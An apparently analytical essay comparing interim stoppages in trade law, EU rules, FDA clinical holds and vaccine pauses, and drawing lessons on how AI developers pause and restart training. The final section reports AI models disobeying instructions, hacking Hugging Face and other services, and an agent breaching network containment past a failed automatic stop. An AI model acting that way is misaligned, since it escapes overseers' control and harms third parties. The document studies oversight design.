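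The last two conditions apply for as long as the measure continues, so a restriction that was lawful on its first day can become unlawful if nobody investigates. The country must seek information that bears on the question, though it doesn't have to find an answer. The information Japan had collected didn't address the central issue of whether differences between varieties changed how well the treatment worked.

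The Appellate Body held that a "reasonable period" has no fixed length and depends on the circumstances, including how hard the missing information is to get and what kind of measure is in place. Japan's duty to review had existed only since January 1995, when the agreement took effect, but the necessary information was relatively easy to collect, so about four years was too long.

A later dispute, *Japan – Apples* (2003), limited when countries can use the exception. Japan argued that scientific uncertainty justified its restrictions to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees. The Appellate Body distinguished uncertainty from insufficient evidence. Evidence is insufficient if it doesn't allow an adequate assessment of the risk. Scientists had studied fire blight for some 200 years. Prevost (2005) argues that such rulings confine the precautionary principle in the agreement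 almost entirely to Article 5.7, with conditions that are "rigorous, yet realistic".

The distinction is useful for AI stoppages. If nobody has yet tested whether a model can escape its sandbox, the evidence is insufficient, and a provisional stoppage gives people time to collect more. If ten good tests have produced mixed results, an eleventh may not settle the question. Reviewers can then estimate the risk, however roughly, and should decide on that estimate instead of waiting for certainty.

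The European Union's own food law has a looser version. Article 7 of Regulation 178/2002 allows provisional measures if an assessment of the available information identifies a possible harm to health but scientific uncertainty persists. The measures must be proportionate and restrict trade no more than necessary. Officials must review them within a reasonable period, which depends on the kind of risk and the kind of information needed. The article describes the measures as "pending further scientific information" but doesn't explicitly require anyone to gather it.

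Without a fixed deadline, a provisional measure can last for decades. The EU has banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones since the 1980s. In 2003, it reclassified the ban on five of the hormones as provisional while it sought fuller evidence. In 2008, the Appellate Body could not determine whether that ban satisfied Article 5.7. The provisional ban is still in force more than 20 years after its adoption.

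Fixed deadlines have the opposite weakness, because research may not finish in time. A developer could combine the two approaches by listing the missing evidence when it stops a run and assigning a person and a date to each test needed to get it. At the review deadline, anyone can check whether the tests took place. If they did but the results are not yet in, there is a reason to discuss more time. If nobody ran them, the developer has no better case for the pause than when it stopped the run.

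### When silence keeps a measure in force

The time limit in the EU's AI Act works in the opposite direction from the American ones. Article 79, as adopted in 2024, requires a national authority to evaluate an AI system if it has "sufficient reason" to suspect that the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the authority finds that the system breaks the Act's rules, it gives the company at most 15 working days to correct the fault or take the system off the market. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority must impose provisional measures, such as a ban on sales in its country, and notify the European Commission and the other member states.

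They then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice the Act prohibits. If none objects, the measure counts as justified under the Act, and authorities in other countries must take suitable measures too. An objection sends the case to the Commission, which has six months from the notification to decide, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. Article 81 sets no default outcome if the Commission misses that deadline.

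A trading suspension ends if the SEC does nothing, whereas a ban under Article 79 is confirmed if neither the Commission nor any of the 26 other governments acts. There is a reasonable case for confirming the ban by default, because the national authority has already completed an evaluation, found a breach and given the company time to fix it. The initial standard for a ban is much higher than for a restraining order. The company also keeps its right to be heard and can go to court.

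But silence is weak evidence that a measure is right. Other authorities may say nothing because they agree with the evaluation, or because they are short of staff and have little interest in a product sold mainly elsewhere. A company that copied this default for its own pauses would have even less reason to trust it, since colleagues may keep quiet to avoid a quarrel or because they are busy.

| Interim order | First bar | Time limit | Renewal | Second bar | If nobody acts |
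|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US restraining order without notice | Sworn facts clearly show immediate, irreparable injury | 14 days | A like period for good cause, or longer by consent | Success in the case and irreparable harm both likely; hardships and public interest favour the order | It lapses |
| US trading suspension | SEC's opinion that investors and the public interest require it | 10 business days | None on the same circumstances | An injunction, or findings after notice and a chance of a hearing | Exchange trading resumes; over-the-counter quotes wait for a broker's review |
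| UK interim order on a doctor | Necessary to protect the public, or in the public's or doctor's interest | 18 months, with reviews at least every six | By a court, up to 12 months each time, with no limit on the number | The same criteria, applied by a court | It lapses |
| WTO Article 5.7 | Insufficient evidence, plus the pertinent information available | Review within a "reasonable period" | No fixed rule; the country must keep seeking evidence | A proper risk assessment | It stays until the country lifts it or loses a dispute |
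| EU food law, Article 7 | Possible harm identified, uncertainty persists | Review within a "reasonable period" | No fixed rule | A more comprehensive risk assessment | It stays until officials or a court end it |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | A breach found and not corrected | Three months for objections, or 30 days for prohibited practices | Not needed | The Commission's decision, if anyone objects | It counts as justified |

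### Lapse by default and permanence by renewal

A pause that lapses by default ends because nobody decided in time whether to extend it. This can happen even when investigators have found a real hazard, because the reviewers were travelling or nobody had prepared the case for a longer pause. The AI waiting period that Amodei proposes could fail this way.

The best protection is to start preparing the longer order while the short one is still in force. Rule 65 does this by giving the next hearing priority over other business, and the SEC did it when it sought an injunction alongside its first suspension of Canadian Javelin. A developer can do the same by using the order that stops the run to set the time of the review and name the reviewers and their substitutes.

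*Sloan* exposed how repeated renewals can make a temporary stop permanent. A developer can guard against this by refusing to extend a stop without new evidence, and by having someone other than the person who ordered it decide on extensions. Capping the number of extensions also helps, although a time limit achieves little if a court can keep extending it, as with orders against British doctors. The danger is greatest when an order has no expiry date, as with American regulators' holds on clinical trials.

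The two failures call for opposite expiry defaults, but a company can set different defaults for missing and inconclusive decisions. In the earlier example, the three-day investigation was worth $24 million on average if somebody acted on its result. If the investigators have finished but the reviewers haven't met, restarting would lose that value, while each day of waiting costs $5 million. Waiting is therefore cheaper on average if the reviewers can meet within 4.8 days. In that situation, a rule could extend the pause once, by two days, and pass the decision to a named substitute.

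If the reviewers have met and still can't tell whether the hazard is real, waiting longer will help only if another test is available. Without one, an ordinary training run should restart, perhaps with the suspect tool switched off. An inconclusive review is a better reason to withhold a model's parameters than to keep a training run paused, because releasing parameters is irreversible.

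## The second bar: how clinical trials are suspended and restarted

FDA stops a drug trial by issuing an order called a clinical hold. The hold has no expiry date, so the trial stays stopped until FDA tells the sponsor (the company or researcher responsible for the trial) that it may resume.

New drugs normally go through three phases of testing in people. Phase 1 mainly tests whether the drug is safe, in a small group, often a few dozen people. Phase 2 looks for signs that it works, and Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or another treatment in a much larger group. Before Phase 1, the sponsor files an investigational new drug application and waits 30 days. If FDA says nothing in that time, the trial may begin.

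### What FDA needs to stop a trial

*Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets FDA hold a Phase 1 trial if it finds "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury" to participants. FDA can also hold a trial without evidence of danger if the application contains too little information to assess the risk. Other grounds are that the investigators aren't qualified, that their brochure about the drug is misleading, or that a trial for a life-threatening disease excludes people who could still have children. FDA can hold a Phase 2 or 3 trial for any of these reasons, or because its design clearly can't meet its aims.

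FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives examples of both main grounds. A drug may contain impurities that suggest a health hazard, or the impurities may not have been analysed well enough to tell. Another example is a plan to dose every volunteer at once with a drug that could cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction. In London in 2006, six men received an experimental antibody called TGN1412 within about an hour of each other, and all six needed intensive care.

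According to FDA's *Clinical Hold Decision*, the agency uses a hold when it "does not believe, or cannot confirm" that a study avoids unreasonable risk. "Cannot confirm" makes the first bar, for imposing a hold, very low, because uncertainty about the risk is enough. An AI developer could adopt the same rule, so that a safety team may stop a run because nobody has tested a new tool, without having to argue that the tool is dangerous.

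Unless patients face immediate and serious risk, FDA must first try to resolve the problem with the sponsor. If that fails, the director of the responsible review division can order a hold by telephone. The order must name the studies it covers and briefly explain why. The sponsor may not put new patients on the drug. It should take existing patients off the drug unless FDA lets them continue for their own safety, because stopping a treatment suddenly can hurt people. FDA then has 30 days to send its reasons in writing.

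FDA's *SOPP 8201* (2026), the procedure for vaccines, gene therapies and other biological products, allows staff to skip the discussion if the sponsor has already stopped the study for safety reasons and is investigating. This saves time, but a sponsor that pauses voluntarily may then lose the power to end its own pause. If an AI regulator did the same, companies would have a reason not to pause, or not to tell anyone if they did.

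### Getting a trial restarted

In its written explanation, FDA tells the sponsor what is wrong and what to fix before the hold can be lifted. The sponsor answers with a "complete response", and FDA then has 30 days to lift the hold or explain why it won't.

A complete response has to address every deficiency in the letter, but FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018) points out that addressing a deficiency isn't the same as resolving it. Staff first check whether the sponsor has answered every question, and only then whether the answers are good enough. If something is missing, the 30-day review period doesn't start. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018) reported that the drug centre now tells sponsors within 14 days whether their response is complete, where previously there was no set date. The biologics centre still allows itself 30 days.

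| Step | Who must act | Time allowed | If the time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a new application | FDA | 30 days | The trial may begin |
| Written reasons for a hold | FDA | 30 days after the order | The hold continues |
| Complete response | Sponsor | No limit | The hold continues |
| Answer to the complete response | FDA | 30 days | The hold continues |

A trial can therefore begin if the time limit expires without word from FDA, but a single telephone call from the agency reverses that default, and the trial then stays stopped until FDA allows it to proceed. FDA must explain its decision and reply to the sponsor by set deadlines, but the sponsor gains no right to proceed if the agency is late.

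FDA also doesn't need better evidence to continue a hold in month six than it needed to impose it on the first day. If the application still contains too little information, the hold stands. The sponsor carries the burden of proof, and its main protection is the list of deficiencies, because a sponsor that knows exactly what FDA wants can provide it. This protection is incomplete, since FDA may find new deficiencies in the response and continue the hold because of them.

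If every study under an application stays on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the application inactive. It may terminate an application that has been inactive for five years. To terminate one sooner, it normally has to propose the termination and let the sponsor respond, unless there is an immediate and substantial danger to health. A permanent stop therefore requires a more demanding procedure than a hold, although much of the evidence may be the same.

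### The objections of 1987

FDA wrote most of these rules in 1987, and its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* records the objections. Some commenters thought the agency should not stop a trial because it disliked the science. One argued that interrupting an expensive study was wrong unless there was a well-founded concern for its participants.

FDA replied that a trial too poorly designed to answer its question exposes people to risk for nothing. But it accepted that holds are costly, and said the words "clearly deficient" were meant to place "a substantial burden on FDA". For Phase 1 trials, it dropped poor design as a reason for a hold, to avoid discouraging new drugs at an early stage. It conceded that some badly designed studies would then go ahead, but it expected few, and it would still have checked their safety. Under the rules, FDA therefore needs a stronger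 case to hold a trial over its quality than over missing safety information.

Other commenters wanted 48 hours' notice of a safety hold and longer notice of other holds. One suggested that a hold without a safety reason should not start until the sponsor had used up all its appeals. FDA rejected both proposals. It wanted to keep the procedure informal and quick because its reviewers have only 30 days to review a new application, and a sponsor can change a running trial substantially without telling them in advance. A hold that waits for every appeal would also come too late for studying a problem before it gets worse.

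The agency conceded some smaller points. It promised a brief explanation with the order itself, and agreed that a deputy could lift a hold by telephone without waiting for the division director. When a commenter asked why a study with six investigators should halt because one was unqualified, FDA answered that the hold would ordinarily cover only that investigator's part. But it extended the deadline for written reasons from the proposed 15 days to 30, because it doubted that its staff could complete a full explanation sooner.

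A month without a full explanation may be tolerable in a trial that takes years, but it would be too long for a training run that a company has stopped for 72 hours. In that case, the exit test should come with the review decision, even if the test is only a page long.

### Stopping part of a trial

Of the 380 holds that the FDA's drug centre issued in fiscal 2022, 121 were partial, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023). A partial hold might ban one study or one part of a study while the rest continues.

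A trial of the cancer drug lorigerlimab is a typical example. Four patients had serious safety events, and one died in a case that doctors linked to the treatment. The developer, MacroGenics, paused enrolment and told the FDA, which imposed a partial hold. CancerNetwork's *FDA Issues Partial Clinical Hold on Lorigerlimab Trial in Gynecologic Cancers* reports that no new patients could join but existing patients could stay on the drug. Stopping a drug that a patient with advanced cancer is tolerating may be more dangerous than continuing it.

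The FDA can also extend a hold to a related product. In January 2026, it stopped trials of two Regenxbio gene therapies, RGX-111 and RGX-121, after a preliminary analysis of one patient's brain tumour. BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'clinical hold'* reports that the patient had received RGX-111. If an AI model escapes its sandbox, its developer must similarly decide whether to pause work on other models trained by the same method. One case is weak evidence about a second product, but it is enough to meet a first bar if the two products share whatever might have caused the harm.

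Lifting a hold doesn't prove that the drug is safe. In January 2022, FDA placed a partial hold on trials combining Gilead's cancer drug magrolimab with another medicine, and lifted it in April. Two years later, Gilead ended a leukaemia trial of magrolimab after an interim analysis found no benefit and a higher risk of death. FDA had much less evidence at the first review, and researchers got the later results only because FDA had let the research continue.

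### How often holds happen and how long they last

In fiscal 2013, FDA's drug centre received 1,410 new applications and put 125 of them (8.9%) on hold in the first 30 days, mostly because of gaps in the sponsors' evidence or planning. Problems with the quality of the drug contributed to 60 of these holds. Clinical problems contributed to 67, but in 62 of those the concern wasn't harm seen in people. Most of those 62 applications lacked safeguards, such as a plan for when to stop dosing a patient who became ill.

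That explains why so many sponsors could fix the problem. By the end of a year, 64 of the 125 applications had become active. The available figures for how long holds last come from quite different groups:

| Holds | Number | Time until lifted |
|---|---|---|
| New drug applications, fiscal 2013 | 125 | Median 111 days, for the 64 lifted within a year |
| Cancer trials, side effects, 2016–2021 | 29 | Median 74 days |
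| Cancer trials, manufacturing problems, 2016–2021 | 7 | Median 108 days |
| Cell and gene therapies, 2020–2022 | 33 | Average 6.2 months, for the roughly 80% lifted |

The median of 111 days leaves out every application still on hold after a year or withdrawn by the sponsor. With those included, the typical wait was probably much closer to a year. The cancer figures come from *Clinical Holds in Early Oncology Drug Development* (Snyder, De Alwis and colleagues, 2022), which counts only holds that companies had made public. CGTLive's *Cell and Gene Therapy Trials Face Disproportionate Amount of Clinical Holds* (2024) describes a conference poster on 94 holds that also gives an average of 6.2 months. The poster covers an overlapping period and may count many of the same holds, so it adds little confirmation.

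If FDA took all the time its deadlines allow, it would spend 60 of Snyder and colleagues' 74 days writing its reasons for the hold and reading the reply. The agency often works faster, but a hold will rarely be short with deadlines this long.

The cost of a clinical hold varies with the size of the company. Holds over side effects coincided with a median 15% fall in the market value of small and medium-sized biotechnology companies, but no fall for large ones. NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024) also warns that holds are especially difficult for young and specialised companies. A small company may have only one drug, while a large one has dozens. Pauses of the same length could likewise inconvenience one AI developer and ruin another.

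Some critics think FDA uses holds to give itself more time. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, told Pink Sheet that questions tend to arrive on day 29 of the first review, and that some trials never come off hold, even after four or five rounds of questions. Peter Marks, who then ran the biologics centre, mainly blamed inexperienced sponsors and incomplete applications, but he has acknowledged that his staff's workload contributes. A short review deadline can therefore lead to long holds, since a reviewer who runs out of time can stop the trial without having found anything wrong. The same could happen under any AI rule that allows work to begin by default on day 30 but lets a regulator stop it for lack of information.

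Courts are a possible check on FDA holds. Regenxbio sued FDA in November 2019 over holds on an earlier eye treatment, complaining that the agency had given no warning and no reasoned explanation. FDA lifted the hold in January 2020, which ended the dispute.

The FDA causes only a small share of early trial stoppages. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* classified 28,561 stopped trials and found that 3.4% stopped because of safety or side effects and 37% because they had too few volunteers.

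### The committee that sees the results first

In a large trial, the sponsor and doctors normally don't know which patients are getting the drug, since their hopes for it might affect how they treat people or record symptoms. To watch for harm, sponsors appoint a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians. At set intervals, the committee privately compares the results of patients who are getting the drug with those of patients who aren't, and recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. The sponsor makes the decision, though few sponsors would want to justify ignoring a warning.

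Each time the committee checks the results, it has another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. Suppose a drug does nothing, and the committee declares success if a difference at least as large as the one it saw had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. It will be wrong 5% of the time if it checks once, and about 14% of the time if it checks at five evenly spaced points.

In 1979, the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that keeps the overall error at 5% by demanding far stronger evidence at the early looks. Let *z* be the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance. A single test at the 5% level requires a *z* of 1.96. With five planned looks, the O'Brien-Fleming boundary at look *k* is

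*z* = 2.04 × √(5/*k*)

| Look | Share of the data | Required *z* | Chance of so large a difference if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | About 1 in 200,000 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which tested the drug propranolol in 3,837 Americans who had survived a heart attack, used a boundary of this kind with seven planned looks at the data. By October 1979, fewer patients were dying on the drug, with a *z* of 2.24. That would have passed an ordinary test, but the boundary at that look was 3.86, so the trial continued. It ended in October 1981, when *z* reached 2.82 against a boundary of 2.23. Some people who died in the placebo group during those two years might have lived on propranolol. But stopping early on a lucky result could have led doctors to prescribe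 a useless drug for decades.

This boundary falls over time because the committee makes the same decision at every look, whether to end the trial for good, and has more data each time. In a tiered stoppage, the bar rises because the stoppage under consideration gets longer, from three days to a month or half a year. Both designs require the strongest evidence when someone wants to make a large commitment on little data.

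A temporary safety pause only delays a trial by some weeks, and the data already collected remain usable. Committees therefore don't wait for a *z* of 4.56 before they suspend dosing, and one unexplained serious illness may be enough. Even for a permanent stop, they usually accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, because patients didn't volunteer to keep taking a potentially lethal drug until its harm was proven beyond doubt.

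Repeated attempts can also make an exit test unreliable. Suppose a flawed AI model has a one-in-five chance of passing the test that would let its training restart. If engineers can rerun the test without repairing anything, the model has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. A developer should therefore set the number of attempts in advance, or require a repair before each new one.

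### AstraZeneca's two restarts

On 6 September 2020, AstraZeneca stopped giving its Covid-19 vaccine in trials around the world. A volunteer in Britain had developed symptoms of transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord that can cause weakness or paralysis. By then, about 18,000 people had received either the vaccine or a comparison injection.

The illness affects only a few people per million each year. If the rate is four per million and the volunteers had been in the trial for three months on average, chance alone would produce an average of 0.018 cases. A single case therefore looks alarming, but doctors would have been just as alarmed by many other rare illnesses. If there were 50 of them, each equally uncommon, the chance of seeing a case of at least one in the trial would be about 59%. One case was a good reason to investigate, but not a strong reason to abandon the vaccine.

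An independent committee reviewed the case, and Britain's medicines regulator allowed vaccinations to resume on 12 September, after a six-day pause. According to the trial's information sheet for volunteers, reviewers had judged the illnesses seen so far either unlikely to be connected with the vaccine or impossible to attribute to it with certainty. So Britain chose to restart the trial on inconclusive evidence and keep monitoring it.

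The US trial resumed on 23 October, 47 days after the pause began, once FDA had examined safety data from all the vaccine's trials worldwide. Both regulators were assessing the same illness, and both let the work continue. FDA's longer review checked the other trials more thoroughly, but it delayed a study planned to enrol 30,000 people during a pandemic. The study's first results came in March 2021, when the United States already had three authorised vaccines, and FDA never authorised this one. A restart in September would have brought the results forward by some weeks, though nobody can say whether that would have changed the outcome.

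Later evidence suggests the warning may not have been a false alarm. In January 2022, the European Medicines Agency's safety committee concluded that a link between the vaccine and transverse myelitis was at least a reasonable possibility, and added the illness to the list of very rare side effects. The British restart still looks right, because the illness was so rare and Covid-19 was killing so many people. The vaccine's best-known serious side effect, blood clots with a low count of platelets (the cells that help blood to clot), was too rare for either review to find. It appeared in the spring of 2021, after millions of people had received the vaccine.

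### Six cases in 6.8 million doses

Soon afterwards, doctors in the United States saw similar clots after Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. On 13 April 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a pause. *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) reported six cases of clots in the veins that drain the brain, along with low platelets, out of more than 6.8 million doses.

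That is less than one case per million, but the agencies had reasons to act on it. The combination is very unusual, it resembled the European cases, and all six patients were women between 18 and 48. Their symptoms had begun 6 to 13 days after the injection, so people vaccinated in the previous fortnight could still fall ill. The pause would have been useful even if no further cases had appeared, because doctors normally treat clots with the blood thinner heparin, which could be dangerous in these patients. The Aesthetic Society's *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* notes that the agencies partly wanted time to make sure doctors could recognise and treat the condition.

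The CDC's panel of vaccine advisers met the next day and put off its vote, because members thought they had too little data to judge who was at risk. POZ, a health magazine, reported that a second meeting would follow on 23 April. Nirav Shah, who spoke for state health officials, objected that "not making a decision is tantamount to making a decision". The vaccine needed only one dose and ordinary refrigeration, so health workers had relied on it for homeless people and others who were hard to reach twice, and these people stayed unprotected during the delay.

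At the second meeting, the panel reviewed 15 confirmed cases, all in women, three of whom had died. For women under 50, the rate was about seven per million doses. CDC's modellers estimated that resuming vaccination for all adults would cause 26 to 45 further cases over six months but prevent 600 to 1,400 deaths from Covid-19. The panel voted 10 to 4 to resume, with one abstention, and several who voted against wanted a stronger warning for younger women. FDA and CDC lifted the pause the same evening, after ten days, and the vaccine's label got a warning about the clots. DW's *US health regulators lift pause on J&J vaccine* (2021) quotes FDA's acting head as saying the "benefits outweigh the risks".

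On day one of the pause, officials suspected that the vaccine caused clots, and by day ten they were fairly sure. They resumed vaccinations anyway, because they had also learned how rare the clots were. If the second bar had depended only on whether the hazard was real, the vaccine would have stayed off the market. A bar based on the break-even probability avoids that mistake.

A year later, the same comparison gave a different result.

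| Date | Confirmed cases | Cases per million doses | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2021 | 6 | 0.9 | Pause |
| 23 April 2021 | 15 | 1.9 | Resume with a warning |
| 5 May 2022 | 60 | 3.2 | Restrict to people who can't or won't take another vaccine |

The figures aren't fully comparable, since the later counts include clots in other parts of the body and doctors had learned what to look for. By May 2022, nine people had died. But the estimated risk had less than doubled since the vote to resume, and the bigger change was that the other vaccines, which didn't cause these clots, had become plentiful. Withholding this one now did much less harm, so a smaller risk could justify doing so. A developer that restarts work after a pause should also set a date to review that decision, since stopping may do less harm by then even if the hazard hasn't changed.

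### What happened to public confidence

Critics often argue that pausing on weak evidence frightens people. In YouGov polls, the share of Americans who considered the Johnson & Johnson vaccine safe fell from 52% before the pause to 37% just after it. Confidence in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines didn't fall in the same way, so people seem to have understood that the warning concerned one product.

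Surveys are less clear about whether the pause put people off vaccination altogether. In a poll later that April by KFF, a health research organisation, about one in five unvaccinated adults said the news had changed their mind about getting a Covid-19 vaccine. Some only wanted a different brand, but others had become less willing to have any. However, 64% of all adults in the same poll had had a dose or wanted one as soon as possible, slightly more than in March. People who already distrusted vaccines may have named the pause as a reason even though it hadn't changed what they did.

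Vaccination numbers don't settle the matter either. The United States was giving about 3.4 million doses a day in mid-April, and the figure then dropped steadily for weeks. Some commentators blamed the pause, but Johnson & Johnson's vaccine had made up less than 5% of doses, and a decline was coming anyway because most of the people eager to be vaccinated had already had an injection.

A pause may also reduce public trust, but polls can't separate its effect from that of the illness that prompted it. Several European governments suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine in March 2021 after reports of blood clots. Soon afterwards, YouGov found that 61% of French people and 55% of Germans thought the vaccine unsafe, while 77% of people in Britain, which hadn't suspended it, thought it safe. But many French people had distrusted the vaccine before the suspension, and people in Britain may have trusted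 it more because it was partly developed there. The clots were also in the news everywhere, which could have reduced trust even without a pause.

Keeping quiet about risks can also do harm. Political scientists at Aarhus University in Denmark ran experiments in which more than 13,000 Danish and American adults read different descriptions of a vaccine. Open descriptions of its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make them more willing, and it reduced trust.

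Use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine never recovered. Americans had received about 8 million doses when the pause ended, and they received fewer than 11 million more in the following year. The pause was one cause, but contamination at a Baltimore factory had also spoiled millions of doses that March and kept supplies short for months.

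## How AI developers started and ended their pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused work in 2026 under their own policies. They worked out most of the restart conditions during the pauses and decided for themselves when they had met them. No regulator sent them a letter listing what they had to fix, as happens when a drug company is put on clinical hold.

### A model withdrawn from OpenAI's own staff

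In the earliest case, OpenAI had built a model to work alone for very long periods and given it to a limited group of employees. During one test, the model published its results on a public website despite instructions to post them only on the company's internal chat system. On another task, it tried to get other systems' private solutions. OpenAI then withdrew the model, and the company's July account mentions no deadline for bringing it back.

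Staff had watched the model overstep its instructions, so this was much more than a suspicion. Their observations were weaker evidence that the model would do serious damage, and OpenAI published no estimate of how likely that was.

The restart conditions were based on the failures. Engineers turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, and built the monitor that can pause a session. They then replayed some of the old cases with the new safeguards in place and restored limited access once they were satisfied with the result.

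Replays are an imperfect exit test because a replay may pass without trouble even if the safeguards don't work, since the model may not have tried anything that time. OpenAI acknowledges that the model doesn't always repeat the same misbehaviour, partly because engineers can't reconstruct the original conditions perfectly. Several weeks after the model's return, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. This is some reassurance, although the company was relying partly on the new monitor to detect any.

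### After the break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week earlier. Fortune reported that the models had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name.

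OpenAI was responding to a confirmed accident, so it did not need a low initial evidence threshold. It halted every research-cluster run that let a frontier model execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. The halt applied to inference (running a model to get output). RL depends on that output, so any RL that relied on such tools also stopped.

OpenAI soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed the stopped jobs one by one. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed changes first. On 18 August, four weeks after the announcement, a significant number of the jobs subject to the strictest controls had still not moved to more secure systems. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that teams would have to wait "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements, according to Business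 Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

Reviewing each job separately let the safer ones restart early and put the burden of proof on the team that wanted to resume. But OpenAI was still defining its security requirements in the weeks after the halt, so a team whose job stopped in July couldn't have known then what it would have to show in August. The FDA gives itself 30 days to tell a sponsor what it must show to resume, and OpenAI seems to have needed about as long.

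OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to look for weaknesses in its own research environments by attacking them, and to extend its monitoring. OpenAI announced the pause only after it ended, so outsiders can't tell whether two weeks was a deadline set at the start or the time the work took. Anyone copying the pause would need to know, because a deadline would have forced a decision even if the repairs weren't ready.

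OpenAI's largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer. In the meantime, the company used smaller training runs and tests to study its models' behaviour, check the safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment. This let OpenAI learn by doing at a scale where a mistake should do less harm. In its August announcement, OpenAI did not name any result that the smaller runs had to achieve. The hold ended on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

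### When OpenAI could not rule out a Critical model

While these stops were under way, OpenAI was testing Astra. On the evening of 6 August, after several days of internal evaluations and advice from experts, it concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking abilities. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), adding that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. A model reaches the Critical level if it can build working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

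The first standard, "cannot rule out," requires very little evidence and puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is below the threshold. As with the FDA's "cannot confirm" and OpenAI's own 30-minute rule, uncertainty alone is enough for a stop. Because OpenAI treats every capability test as a lower bound, it would have a hard time ruling out much for a model as strong as Astra.

OpenAI paused only internal activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and limited access to networks and tools. Activities that met the controls could continue while the company kept testing how dangerous Astra was. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place, as the *Preparedness Framework* requires.

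In those tests, Astra built working attacks on a web browser and on a hardened operating system, and OpenAI concluded that it met the Critical threshold, as suspected. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, the company said it would release Astra soon. It would reserve the most advanced hacking features for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

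This pause came closer than any other in 2026 to having a second evidence test, but the stronger evidence preceded a release rather than a longer pause. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because under the framework a restart depends on whether the safeguards are adequate, even if the hazard is real. American officials likewise resumed Johnson & Johnson vaccinations after establishing that the clots were real but rare.

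But everything then depends on the judgment that the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI wants them to stop criminals from using Astra and Astra from taking unauthorised actions. Testers can check fairly directly whether a model refuses a criminal's request, but it is much harder to establish that a model will stay within its authority during long unsupervised work. OpenAI's next two pauses both concerned this second problem.

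### Eleven days from 20 September

On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot, although it was supposed to have no live internet access. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that this failure led to confusion about whether the run should have stopped at all. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

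A month earlier, OpenAI had announced its 30-minute rule for highest-priority alerts. If this alert had that priority, the run continued for about two hours too long, but the alert may have had a lower one. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI's follow-up found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and the monitoring had rated the severity of some of them too low. In some cases, the company had assumed that an agent had not reached the outside at all because it failed to get the information it wanted. Faster detection would not have corrected that assumption or the low ratings.

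OpenAI stopped the affected run and later extended the pause to all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and to their use with tools. The company's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. Other runs presumably relied on the same network controls, so the safety case for them was weaker too.

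A safety case can thus provide a clear trigger for a pause. If an assumption fails, the permission that depended on it should lapse, without anyone first estimating how dangerous the model is. With the invented costs used earlier, an 11-day stop would cost $57 million and break even at a 1.1% chance of a $10 billion harm. A proven gap in the containment of OpenAI's strongest models may well pose that much risk, though the company published no estimate.

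This time OpenAI published restart conditions while the work was still stopped. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI set no deadline. Read literally, the red-teaming condition required only more testing, so OpenAI could have met it even if the tests found many weaknesses.

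OpenAI's tests before restarting found problems that its original repair had not fixed. The company had cut most of its research systems' outside connections after July but kept a few, such as those for logging. When it used its own AI agents to attack the system, they found vulnerabilities in almost every service that used those connections, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. If OpenAI had restarted as soon as it closed the first gap, many of these might have stayed open. An exit test that covered only the fault that caused the pause would have missed them.

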